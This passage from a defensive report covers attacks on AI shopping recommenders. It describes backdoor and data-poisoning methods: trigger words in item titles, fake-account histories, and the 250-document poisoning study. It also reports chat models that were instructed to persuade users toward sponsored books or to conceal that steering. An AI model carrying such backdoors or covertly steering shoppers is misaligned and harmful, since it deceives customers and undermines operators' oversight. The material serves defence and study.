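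A risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. "Risky" covered fake shops, sellers of counterfeits, and dead sites, whose addresses anyone could buy and reuse. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports 351 suspected fakes and 367 dead sites. Because these are counts of websites, they don't establish how many answers contained a fake shop.

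There are other reasons to be cautious about Podqi's results. An answer counted as risky even when the chatbot warned about the site, according to Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026). Podqi wrote the questions and chose the brands, which included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so the rates don't describe ordinary shopping. Podqi also has a commercial interest in the result. Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion* describes Podqi's product as a platform that scans for counterfeits and rogue domains and automates enforcement, and Infobae notes that one of the tested brands, Madhappy, is a client.

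*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), drawing on The Verge's report, describes a test in which chatbots rarely warned shoppers about risky sites. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of such answers and Perplexity in 2%. Even a warning didn't always help. In one answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT cautioned that cheap copies were common and then cited a dead site as its source.

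Questions about a brand's regional websites produced the worst results, with a risky site in 16% of answers. These included answers about some forty brands that have no regional shop. Of the risky sites in this group, 36% had a country ending or a region's name in their address, so a local-looking address is weak evidence that a brand has a local branch.

Other tests found similar problems. Infobae reports that in July the firm Searchable asked the same three services over 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 answers with web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. Perplexity again did worst, at 10%, but ChatGPT (4%) did slightly better than Gemini (5%), so Podqi's ranking of those two may not be stable. ConsumerAffairs describes an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test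 runs.

TechSpot reports that ChatGPT's shopping results included cloned websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, and that these sites take orders, deliver nothing and steal payment details. OpenAI said it had removed the Russell & Bromley clones from its search index, but such removals come after shoppers have seen the links.

A merchant check examines each link before the customer sees it. Podqi advises shoppers to find a brand's local shop through its main website, and an assistant could apply this as a fixed rule, accepting a regional shop only if the main site links to it. The assistant would still have to identify the right main site, and in Podqi's test, Perplexity presented the wrong page as the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy. The rule would also exclude honest independent retailers, so the operator would need a separate list of retailers it has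 verified. Odd prices or a recent change of address can help with the remaining cases, but these signs are inconclusive, so a check that uses them will make mistakes.

### What a "Sponsored" label changes

Disclosure leaves the recommendation in place and tells the customer that someone is promoting it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested disclosure at Princeton University with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, using either a search page or a chat assistant running on one of five frontier models. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

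After the task, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and which books it favoured. Detection accuracy in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who had noticed no steering scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
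| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with an upfront warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasion with an instruction to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants who saw both the warning and the labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.47). The warning and labels may still have an effect. Each group had only about 400 people, and the published standard errors imply a rough 95% interval from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 1 point. The labelled group also took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one, which could have affected the comparison. But even a fall of 12.5 points would leave almost half the participants choosing a sponsored book, about twice the rate on the search page.

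Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not take them into account when weighing the chatbot's advice. The models wrote much the same text with or without labels, and occasionally presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality.

Disclosure has a more basic weakness against a promotion attack, because a shop can label only the promotions it knows about. These include a book it has been paid to promote, but not a kettle that has been manipulated without its knowledge. The operator in the experiment knew every promoted item, so the experiment tested labels under favourable conditions.

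The experiment also suggests that a grounding check, which compares claims with the record, would leave most of the persuasion intact. Outright fabrication was only 3 points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. The models relied instead on emphasis, using superlatives and emotional language 96 points more often for sponsored books, writing on average 67 more words about them, and adding caveats to the alternatives. Those caveats, along with flat descriptions of the alternatives, had the strongest association with choosing a sponsored book, but the association may not be causal because the models decided when to use each technique.

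Stricter rules for the text look more promising than a label. When the assistant put sponsored books first but used their original descriptions, 26.8% of participants chose one, not significantly more than with the search page. A shop could show text from the item record instead of the model's own prose, or require the same length and format for every item and forbid remarks about rivals. The 26.8% is probably the best case, because the model in that condition wasn't instructed to persuade anyone, and sellers in a marketplace may write persuasive descriptions themselves. Salvi and colleagues propose changes earlier in the process, including separating recommendation from commercial objectives and having system prompts independently audited.

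### Confirmation before an agent buys

When an agent can buy as well as recommend, its final output is a payment. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports that across 6,156 Christmas shopping runs, nine models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Claude Opus never did, so the risk depends heavily on the choice of model, but an operator can't assume that the next version of a model will avoid fake deals as reliably.

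Software can exactly enforce a rule that no payment goes through without the user's approval, as long as the rule is in the payment system and not in the model's instructions. The approval should cover one item, one seller and one total. If it covers only "a kettle", manipulated text could still change which kettle the agent buys. The confirmation screen should take its details from the shop's records rather than the model's summary, which may repeat whatever misled the model.

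The user is less certain to notice a bad purchase. The Princeton experiment gives a rough indication. Participants could keep their book or take $1, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the persuasion groups, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

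An ordinary confirmation screen contains much less information than that debriefing did. It should work best for problems a buyer can see at a glance, such as a wrong total or an unfamiliar seller. It probably does less for someone the assistant has already convinced. Asking too often may also turn approval into a habit, so small repeat orders from a known seller could go through without confirmation, under a spending limit the user has set.

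### A real item in the wrong place

The main objection to output safeguards is that a manipulated recommendation can pass every validity check. Suppose a seller changes three words in a kettle's title, and the kettle rises from 40th place to second. The kettle exists and is in stock, its price is correct and its seller is genuine, so it passes. The objection applies to most of the attacks described so far, because a promotion attack normally promotes something that the attacker really sells.

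A cap on exposure can limit the damage without judging the item's text. The software counts how many lists each item appears in per day and leaves the item out once it reaches a limit. One possible limit is the larger of m and g × b, where b is the item's recent daily average, g is the growth the shop allows, and m is a minimum that gives new products a chance. With g = 2 and m = 1,000, a kettle that normally appears in 2,000 lists a day can appear in up to 4,000, and a new kettle can appear in up to 1,000. A person must review any appearances above the limit before they are allowed.

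Such a cap would help most against large attacks. In Guan and colleagues' experiment, the promoted item went from appearing in no user's top 20 to appearing in about 72% of them, and almost any cap would have prevented most of that rise. For the word-substitution attack on RecFormer, a cap of twice the normal level would have held exposure for sports goods to 0.56% instead of 1.55%. Zhao and colleagues' combined attack had a much smaller effect. In a shop that makes two million lists a day, it would take an item from 210 lists to 810, which is still below the minimum allowance every item gets, so the cap would not limit it.

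Attackers who know about the cap can work around it. If the shop recalculates the average every week, an item that always reaches its limit can grow from 2,000 lists a day to 16,000 in three weeks. Longer-term monitoring would have to catch this growth. An attacker can also concentrate the gain on a small group. The AlignPoison backdoor, for example, affects only users whose history ends with a particular popular product. If the shop has 20,000 such customers and exposure among them rises by 43.3 percentage points, as it did on one dataset, the promoted item gains about 8,660 lists, which may be within the limit for an item that already sells well. The shop would need separate caps for different groups of customers to catch this.

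Independent re-ranking addresses manipulation of an item's rank. A second ranker orders the same 100 candidates using data such as purchases, returns and complaints, without reading any text that sellers write. The shop then recommends only items that both rankers place in their top 30. If the language model ranks the manipulated kettle second and the other ranker puts it 60th, the shop doesn't recommend the kettle, even if nobody has identified what was wrong with its title.

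Fake accounts affected RecFormer and the AlignPoison recommenders differently, which suggests that the two kinds of ranker have different weaknesses. An attacker may therefore have to manipulate both the text and the behaviour data, which takes more work but is possible, as in Zhao and colleagues' combined attack. New products also have no purchases to rank them by, so the shop would have to reserve some places for them, and a manipulated new listing could take one.

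The second ranker can also become less independent of the language model over time. If the kettle's new title makes the language model rank it too high for a month before the shop adds the second ranker, customers will click on the kettle and buy it during that month. A second ranker trained on those records will place the kettle higher too. The shop can reduce this effect by training the second ranker only on purchases that didn't begin with the assistant's recommendation, but this leaves less training data.

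## Preventing the fault during development

Output checks can miss a fault that the model has already learned from its training data. Suppose the fictional shop fine-tunes its language model on last year's purchases, and fake accounts made some of those purchases to teach the model to favour one seller's kettles. The model's recommendations can pass every validity check, and a second ranker trained on the same purchases may well agree with them. The shop's best chance to stop this fault is therefore before release.

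Removing a fault from the training data also saves repeated work, because the software doesn't then have to catch it in any of the two million lists the shop makes each day. Before training, developers can also compare all two million customer histories, which makes it much easier to notice that 20,000 accounts bought the same obscure kettle. At request time, the software has only one customer's history, which may look ordinary.

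### How a backdoor gets into the shop's own data

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's weights using the operator's examples. In a recommender, each example typically contains a customer's history, a list of candidate titles, and the item the customer chose next. Training raises the probability the model assigns to that item. The model therefore learns from both customers' behaviour and sellers' titles, and an attacker who controls some of each can train it to associate the two.

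*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) presents a backdoor attack called BadRec. The attacker adds a trigger to a few item titles, then creates fake users who choose those items. The fake users' earlier histories are random or copied from real customers, so only the trigger consistently predicts their choice, and the model learns to recommend any item whose title contains it. In the paper's scenario, an employee plants the backdoor and sells the trigger to retailers, who add it to their own titles. An outside company that trains the model could do the same.

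They tested the attack on music, film and game data with LLaRA, a recommender that combines item titles with vectors from a conventional recommender. Fake examples made up 1% of the training data. For each test case, they put the trigger into one randomly chosen candidate. The poisoned models recommended that candidate in 96% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 7% for models trained on clean data. With TALLRec, a recommender that answers yes or no about a single item, one poisoned example in a training set of 16 was enough for the attack to work.

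The poisoned LLaRA models showed no sign of damage on ordinary requests. They were slightly more accurate than the clean model in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger type and trigger position. Judging from the published fractions, there were only about 120 test cases for music and 95 for films. These small differences in accuracy are therefore probably due to chance, but the increase in exposure is far too large for chance to explain.

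### A scanner that trains on synthetic triggers

The defence that Ning and colleagues propose, P-Scanner, is a language model that reads a title and answers whether it contains something that doesn't belong. Nobody knows the attacker's trigger in advance, so the scanner has to learn from invented ones:

1. Software picks random tokens, and a second language model rewrites them into more natural triggers.
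2. The software inserts these triggers into honest titles and fine-tunes the scanner to tell altered titles from unaltered ones. It starts with the random tokens, which are easier to spot, and gradually adds the rewritten ones.
3. The second model then learns to produce more of the triggers that the scanner gets wrong, and the cycle repeats.

The training titles came from Netflix, and the tests used the other three datasets. When the scanner flags a candidate, the software removes it before the recommender chooses. The table gives results for triggers at the end of the title. Accuracy is the share of valid answers that name the right item when no candidate carries a trigger.

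| Data | Trigger | Triggered item recommended, without and with scanner | Accuracy, without and with scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Characters | 99%, 0% | 50%, 41% |
| Music | Word | 99%, 52% | 51%, 45% |
| Music | Sentence | 100%, 8% | 52%, 45% |
| Films | Characters | 96%, 0% | 47%, 42% |
| Films | Word | 99%, 32% | 47%, 46% |
| Films | Sentence | 98%, 9% | 43%, 40% |
| Games | Characters | 99%, 0% | 44%, 42% |
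| Games | Word | 100%, 25% | 47%, 43% |
| Games | Sentence | 99%, 4% | 43%, 41% |

The scanner works very well against odd strings of characters but much less well against single words, presumably because an ordinary word can fit into a title. The table gives attack success rates, not recall, but the backdoor works almost every time a triggered item reaches the recommender, so the remaining success rate should be close to the scanner's miss rate. If so, the scanner missed between a quarter and a half of the word triggers in the table.

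With the scanner, accuracy fell in all nine rows, by about four points on average, probably because the scanner removes some honest items. Ning and colleagues nevertheless say that it maintains recommendation performance. Other defences did worse. Rewriting every title with a language model cut the success rate of character triggers on the music data to 5%, but accuracy fell from 50% to 30%. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt had almost no effect.

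P-Scanner leaves the backdoor in the recommender and removes only the items that would activate it. The shop could also run the scanner on its training data and delete suspicious examples before fine-tuning, to keep the model from learning the backdoor. Ning and colleagues tested the scanner only on the candidates given to an already poisoned model.

### Cleaning the data or reducing a user's influence

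The most direct way to protect training is to remove or correct bad records beforehand. Wang and colleagues describe several ways of using language models for this. One method replaces suspicious interactions with more plausible ones. Another uses a conventional filter to find possible noise and saves money by sending only the difficult cases to the language model.

Deleting a record on suspicion alone is drastic. *LoRec*, a method from early 2024, instead reduces a suspicious user's influence on training. It predates most work on generative recommenders, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested it on conventional systems that predict a user's next item. They used a language model only to help judge the users.

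LoRec estimates the probability that each user is fake, using labelled fake accounts, the recommender's representation of each user's history, and a language model's assessment of whether that history looks fraudulent. It also gives each user a score. At each update, it subtracts one point from the score of every user whose estimated probability is above average and divides those points equally among the other users. A user's weight in training is σ(s)/σ(s₀), where s is the current score, s₀ is the starting score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

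Suppose there are 1,000 users and 200 are above the average at each update. Those 200 lose one point each and the other 800 gain 0.25. An honest customer whom the software wrongly suspects in one update out of five ends up where she started. A fake account that starts at 2 and that the software suspects every time falls to −3 after five updates, and its weight drops to about 5% of the original.

The table shows the percentage of genuine users who had a promoted item in their top 50, on Amazon games data with 1% fake users. Without an attack, the figure was zero. The random attack fills the fake users' histories with random items, and the bandwagon attack fills them with popular ones. The other two attacks use optimisation to choose the items.

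| Attack | No defence | Data denoising | Fraud detector | Adversarial training | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.889 | 0.633 | 0.819 | 0.377 | 0.068 |
| Bandwagon | 0.904 | 1.106 | 0.895 | 0.756 | 0.105 |
| DP | 0.458 | 0.334 | 0.506 | 0.449 | 0.103 |
| Rev | 0.858 | 1.132 | 0.950 | 0.362 | 0.080 |

The denoising method looks for items that don't fit the rest of a user's history. It reduced the promoted item's exposure in two attacks and increased it in the other two, so cleaning data by consistency alone can make an attack more effective. LoRec did much better against all four. In a shop with two million customers, its result against the bandwagon attack would mean about 2,100 people seeing the promoted item instead of 18,080.

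LoRec and the fraud detector were both trained on labelled examples of the bandwagon attack only. The detector hardly helped even against that attack and made two of the others slightly worse, while LoRec reduced the effect of all four by at least three quarters. This is good evidence that a defence can generalise beyond the attack it was trained on, at least among attacks that use fake accounts. The labelled set was large, equal to a tenth of the user base. A shop probably doesn't have 200,000 confirmed fake accounts, but it can generate labelled examples by simulating a known attack.

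### Training on altered text

Developers can also train the recommender on an honest title and an altered version, with the same correct answer for both, so that it learns to ignore the change. This is a form of adversarial training, or training on deliberately difficult inputs. P-Scanner applies adversarial training to a detector by fine-tuning a language model on altered titles. When Ning and colleagues replaced that model with a general-purpose one, the detector flagged many honest items and recommendations got substantially worse.

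That result concerns a scanner, and a recommender may not benefit as much. The adversarial training in the LoRec table slightly changed the model's parameters, not the item text, and reduced exposure by 2% to 58%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results are weak because adversarial training normally prepares a model for the changes that hurt its accuracy most, but a promotion attack can succeed without hurting accuracy. A shop that trains on altered titles should therefore choose alterations that raise an item's rank, and penalise that rise.

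### Repairing a customer's history with evidence from other customers

A well-trained recommender can still infer the wrong preferences from a customer's history if it contains misleading items, such as a product she clicked on because of a deceptive picture. *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (Ning, Fan and Li, 2025) proposes a method called RETURN for this case. Developers prepare the evidence in advance, but RETURN repairs the history at request time.

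The software first counts how often each pair of items appears in the same customer's history, and how far apart they are. Suppose a customer's history contains a kettle, a teapot, mugs and a fishing reel. If no other customer's history combines the reel with any of the other three items, the software deletes it. If the combination exists but is rare, the software may replace the reel with something that fits better. Because the number of misleading items is unknown, the software makes ten repaired versions of the history with different numbers of changes, gets recommendations for each, and combines the recommendations by vote.

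In the tests, an attack inserted three items into each history. On data from the shopping platform Taobao, the share of cases with the right item in the top five fell from 14.2% to 8.6%, and RETURN raised it to 11.2%. On film data, the share fell from 21.2% to 6.5%, and RETURN raised it to 13.8%. RETURN recovered only about half the loss on both datasets, although Ning and colleagues describe the Taobao result as nearly reaching normal performance. A much simpler perplexity filter, which deletes the three least predictable items, reached 13.0% on the film data but helped less on Taobao.

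Using ten repaired histories also requires ten calls to the recommender per request, or 20 million a day in the fictional shop. The customer may also really have taken up fishing, in which case the history needed no repair. Ning and colleagues report little loss for people with unaltered histories, but that is an average, and the results may be worse for people with unusual tastes.

RETURN depends on genuine records of other customers. Ning and colleagues took these records from the recommender's training data and assumed the recommender was sound. If fake accounts have already combined the reel with popular kettles, RETURN will count those combinations as evidence that the reel belongs. Their tests also measured lost accuracy, so they don't show how well RETURN would stop the promotion of a chosen item.

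### What to test before release

Even good training defences miss things, so the shop needs a test that can stop a release. Deldjoo and colleagues offer a starting point in their 2025 proposal for holistic evaluation, which is a framework rather than an experiment. They ask evaluators to specify which output they are judging, why, how, by which measure, at which stage of the system and for whom.

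One of their invented examples shows the need for several measures. A traveller asks for an eco-friendly trip in Europe for under $500. The system suggests Copenhagen for $800 and truthfully says that this is over budget, so the answer is accurate but unhelpful. Another answer suggests a trip to Berlin that fits the budget but adds a disparaging remark about cities in poorer countries. A single accuracy score could miss either problem.

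Their five dimensions are relevance, fairness and safety, factual accuracy, diversity, and compliance with the platform's policies. These don't include resistance to promotion, so a shop has to add it. A release test for the kettle shop could work as follows.

The shop measures clean accuracy, which is how often the model correctly predicts purchases that the shop kept out of training. This shows how much the defences reduce accuracy, such as the four points lost to P-Scanner. It can't reveal a backdoor, since BadRec's poisoned models would have passed the check.

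In a private copy of the catalogue, testers alter the titles of a few hundred unpopular items using known attack methods, then compare how often the system recommends those items before and after the change. They should report results separately for customers with different recent purchases, because the AlignPoison backdoor worked only when a customer had recently bought one particular product.

Backdoors are harder to test for because the testers don't know the trigger. They can compare every item's exposure under the old and new models, which may reveal poisoned items whose titles still contain the trigger. This comparison would miss a seller who removes the trigger before the test and restores it later. The shop can also plant harmless backdoors in a copy of the training data to measure how often its cleaning process catches them, but a good result wouldn't prove that a particular model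 is clean.

**Invented items.** Testers count recommendations and product claims that match nothing in the catalogue. Sample size matters because even if 1,000 test requests produce no invented items, the true rate could still be about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), which is 6,000 lists a day in this shop.

**Privacy leaks.** Testers put made-up personal details in the system and try to get them out. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, using a simulation where language-model agents represented 100 users and the films they rated. They placed 13 kinds of invented personal data in the user agents' memories and counted how many leaked in conversation.

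A recommender can also reveal whose data it has used. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) tested four ways to find out whether a particular user's history was in the prompt as an example. Three of them, including simply asking the model, worked well when the system had no defence. Cleaning the prompt made asking the model almost completely ineffective, so a system that fails this test can pass it after a small change.

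The reverse can also happen, so the shop should repeat the whole set after each change to the model or its prompt. Deldjoo and colleagues warn that continual updates may invalidate behaviour that developers have already tested. Hu and colleagues found that personal data leaked faster, and the final leakage rate was clearly higher, when each user agent could deal with two or three films per turn instead of one. A developer might see this setting as a convenience and find no reason to repeat a privacy test after changing it.

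### New seller text after training ends

Sellers can rewrite their titles every day, but the model's weights do not change until the next training run. A defence trained on examples may therefore be out of date soon after release. Yang and colleagues point out that research on trigger detectors for these recommenders focuses on unnatural tokens and leaves fluent promotional rewrites largely unexplored. P-Scanner's trouble with single words suggests that this is a real gap, since a fluent rewrite may contain nothing unusual.

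There appears to be no published attempt to break LoRec or RETURN with an attack designed after them, so whether they would withstand one remains an open question. Guan and colleagues defeated three other filters in 2026, which does not show that LoRec, RETURN or P-Scanner would fail. However, their attack also altered pictures, which none of those three methods examines. Hou and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing defences had limited effect against data poisoning.

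Supporters of development safeguards can answer that the shop can keep training, adding examples each time it discovers a new attack. LoRec's results suggest that the shop wouldn't need an example of every attack, and P-Scanner's training already searches for triggers that the scanner misses.

How convincing this is depends on what the shop retrains. In the RETURN paper, Ning and colleagues call frequent retraining of large recommenders infeasible because the models have so many parameters. With monthly retraining, a trick that appears at a random time will work for 15 days on average before the next run, and longer if nobody has recognised it by then. Each run also requires another full release test and takes in new data from customers and sellers, which gives attackers another chance to plant a backdoor.

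Retraining may not remove an old backdoor either. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning as little as 0.1% of a model's initial training data can have effects that survive extensive fine-tuning. Although this finding concerns initial training, it is a reason for the shop to start each run from a trusted base model rather than last month's weights.

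It makes more sense to retrain the detectors often and the recommender rarely. A title scanner is separate from the recommender and can run offline, so the shop could update it every week without changing how the recommender ranks honest items, except those the scanner wrongly removes. Frequent updates shorten the delay in catching altered titles, although somebody still has to notice the new trick first. For fake histories, the shop should check most carefully just before the recommender trains, because that is its last chance to remove them without replacing the model.

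## Checking models, data and tools from third parties

Starting each training run from a trusted base model helps only if the shop has good reason to trust that model. Few shops train a language model from scratch. Most download one or pay to use one over the internet, and add datasets, software libraries and tools from other suppliers. The fictional shop may have written little more than the code that connects these parts.

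Third-party components need checking mainly because their faults can bypass the input filter. The filter checks titles, reviews and web pages, so it would miss malicious code in a software library, which could switch the filter off once it runs. Nor can the filter detect a backdoor in a downloaded model until someone uses the trigger, which may be an ordinary word. The filter itself may also depend on a third party. GuardAgent, for example, runs on OpenAI's GPT models.

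Ordinary software faults in third-party components matter as much as faults specific to language models. For example, ChatGPT leaked active users' names, email addresses and payment addresses because of a problem in its open-source dependencies (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025, *LLM in the Middle*).

### Nine parts the shop didn't make

If the shop ranks items with a downloaded model and judges suspicious listings with one hosted on a supplier's computers, its suppliers could affect the recommender in nine places.

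| Part | Its job in the shop | What a fault could change |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Ranks the 100 candidates and writes explanations | Any ranking or explanation, perhaps only when a trigger is present |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Adapts the base model to shopping | The same things, from a much smaller file |
| Text encoder | Turns requests and descriptions into vectors | Which items reach the 100 candidates |
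| Public dataset | Provides extra training examples | What the model learns about brands and products |
| Seller feed | Delivers titles, prices and stock levels | Item text, and the records that output checks rely on |
| Review provider | Delivers reviews from other sites | Review excerpts in the prompt, and star ratings |
| Software library | Runs the model and moves data around | Anything the shop's software can reach, including passwords |
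| Hosted interface | Sends listings to the hosted judge | Which listings the judge flags, and who sees the data |
| Agent tool | Searches the web or places orders | Text in the prompt, and the agent's actions |

The input filter can check data from the seller feed and the review provider, as well as text returned by a search tool. It does little about the other third-party parts.

The adapter needs as much scrutiny as the base model, although it is far smaller. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers for that matrix, or 0.4% as many. But BA has the same shape as W, and adding it can change every entry the model uses, so a small download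 can alter every ranking the model produces.

*LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists malicious adapters as a risk. In its scenario closest to a promotion attack, someone poisons a public dataset, and a developer fine-tunes a model on it, creating a backdoor that subtly favours certain companies. OWASP labels several other scenarios as actual attacks, but not this one.

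### A backdoor from 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tests whether an attacker must control a large share of the training data to poison a base model. If so, poisoning would be a remote worry, because a big model learns from hundreds of billions of tokens. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Training on these documents made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

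The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. They considered a rise of 50 noticeable damage, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 in every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was still vulnerable even though it had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

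Gibberish is of no use to an attacker who wants to promote a product, and customers would notice it at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment doesn't prove 250 documents could make a frontier model do something like steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models.

Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours in smaller experiments. In one, they continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The finding therefore extends beyond gibberish, but none of the three behaviours requires the model to compare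 products and favour one seller.

If the same rule held for recommenders, an attack like AlignPoison on the fictional shop might need only a few hundred fake histories instead of 20,000. But Souly and colleagues didn't test a recommender, and customer histories differ from web documents in many ways. A shop could test the rule privately by keeping the number of planted histories fixed while adding more honest data.

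Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. The shop's own fine-tuning might therefore weaken an inherited backdoor, but the effect is too uncertain to rely on.

The shop can't confirm that the downloaded model is safe by inspecting the file, either. OWASP describes models as black boxes and says that inspecting them gives little assurance. It recommends extensive adversarial testing for the intended use, and warns that a supplier can tune a model to pass published benchmarks. The kettle shop would therefore test the model on its own listings and keep the test cases private.

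### Pinned versions and the LiteLLM compromise

The simplest control over a downloaded part is pinning, which means fixing exactly which file the shop uses. Developers record the version number and preferably also a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. With a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to alter or replace the file without changing the hash. The installer computes the hash of whatever it downloads and rejects a file that doesn't match.

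Pinning can prevent attacks like the one on LiteLLM, a software library that lets a program call models from many suppliers in the same way. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. FutureSearch was the first to report the problem to PyPI. According to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the compromised release stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's applications.

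LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the compromise appears to have come from Trivy, a security scanner the developers used on their own software. The scanner was therefore another third-party tool that needed checking. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs, were unaffected because the image pinned its dependencies and didn't rely on the malicious packages.

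Sources disagree about how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, put it at about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC in *Security Townhall Updates*. *When security scanners become the weapon*, by the security company Integrity360, gives a timeline in which PyPI quarantined the project at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. The longer estimate seems more likely, because the same timeline shows that FutureSearch discovered the compromise at 11:48, after the 40 minutes would have ended. The discovery was partly luck, since a mistake in the malware crashed one of FutureSearch's machines, and a better-written version might have stayed up for longer.

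Pinning doesn't help if an attacker replaced the file before the shop first recorded its hash, because the shop has then pinned the attacker's file. The hash should therefore come from the original publisher through a separate channel. A model's name isn't enough to identify it. In an example from OWASP, an attacker publishes a fake copy of WizardLM, a popular model, under the same name after the original has disappeared.

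The other weakness of pinning is that a pinned part keeps its old security holes. OWASP recommends maintained versions and a patching policy, both of which require updates. A reasonable compromise is to wait about a week before installing routine updates and to review urgent security fixes by hand. That delay would have kept both malicious LiteLLM versions out of the shop, but it works only because other people install updates first and notice any problems.

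### What a signature proves

A hash shows that two files are the same, while a digital signature also shows who published the file. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. The shop computes the hash again and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If someone has altered the file, or signed it with a different key, the check fails. An attacker who breaks into a download page can replace both a file and the hash listed beside it, but can't produce a valid signature without access to the publisher's private key.

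In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a maker of tools for building websites, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), named after the malware, explains that they stole a token that the build system used to prove its identity and used it to create valid attestations, which are signed statements about where and how a package was built. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some in the namespace of the AI company Mistral.

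Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026) reports an analysis by the security company Socket, which suspected that malicious code in the packages stole credentials from build systems. At least one of the packages normally has over 12 million downloads a week, but that figure doesn't show how many people downloaded a malicious version.

SLSA is a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. The SLSA project disputes press reports that the malicious packages had met its Level 3. It argues that the attestations were valid but the build platform lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires. The project has an interest in defending its standard. Even if it is right, a shop that checked only whether the attestations were valid would have accepted the packages. The shop also needs to know which build platform produced a package and whether to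 trust that platform.

None of these incident accounts describes an attack on a recommender. Both compromises involved malware that stole credentials, and neither appears to have been an attempt to promote a product. They are still relevant because an attacker with the shop's passwords might be able to edit its catalogue, stored notes or model, though this is an inference. The evidence that a third-party model could favour a seller comes from experiments such as BadRec.

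Even a genuine signature proves only who released a file, not that the model is free of backdoors. Suppose a supplier trains a model on web text without noticing that it contains 250 poisoned documents, which give the model a backdoor. The supplier then signs the model. The shop's check succeeds because the file came from that supplier and hasn't changed since, but the backdoor is still there.

OWASP recommends signatures and hashes to compensate for the weak provenance of published models, which lack a checkable record of where they came from and who changed them. Many models come with a model card, a document that describes the model and its training, but a card doesn't guarantee the model's origin because an attacker can write a convincing one.

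### Keeping a list of what is inside

A bill of materials lists the parts of a system with their versions and suppliers. On the day of the LiteLLM compromise, a shop with an up-to-date list could have searched it for the two bad versions and found within minutes which systems used them, instead of searching every server. Without the list, a shop might not even know it used LiteLLM, because another tool could have installed it as a dependency.

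A software bill of materials lists libraries and other programs, and an AI bill of materials adds models and data. For the shop's adapter, a useful entry would contain its hash, the hash of the base model it modifies, the datasets used to train it, the supplier's name and the date of the shop's last test. If a public dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the shop can find every model trained on it. OWASP considers AI bills of materials an emerging practice and suggests starting with CycloneDX, its own format. It also recommends recording licences, since some dataset licences restrict commercial use.

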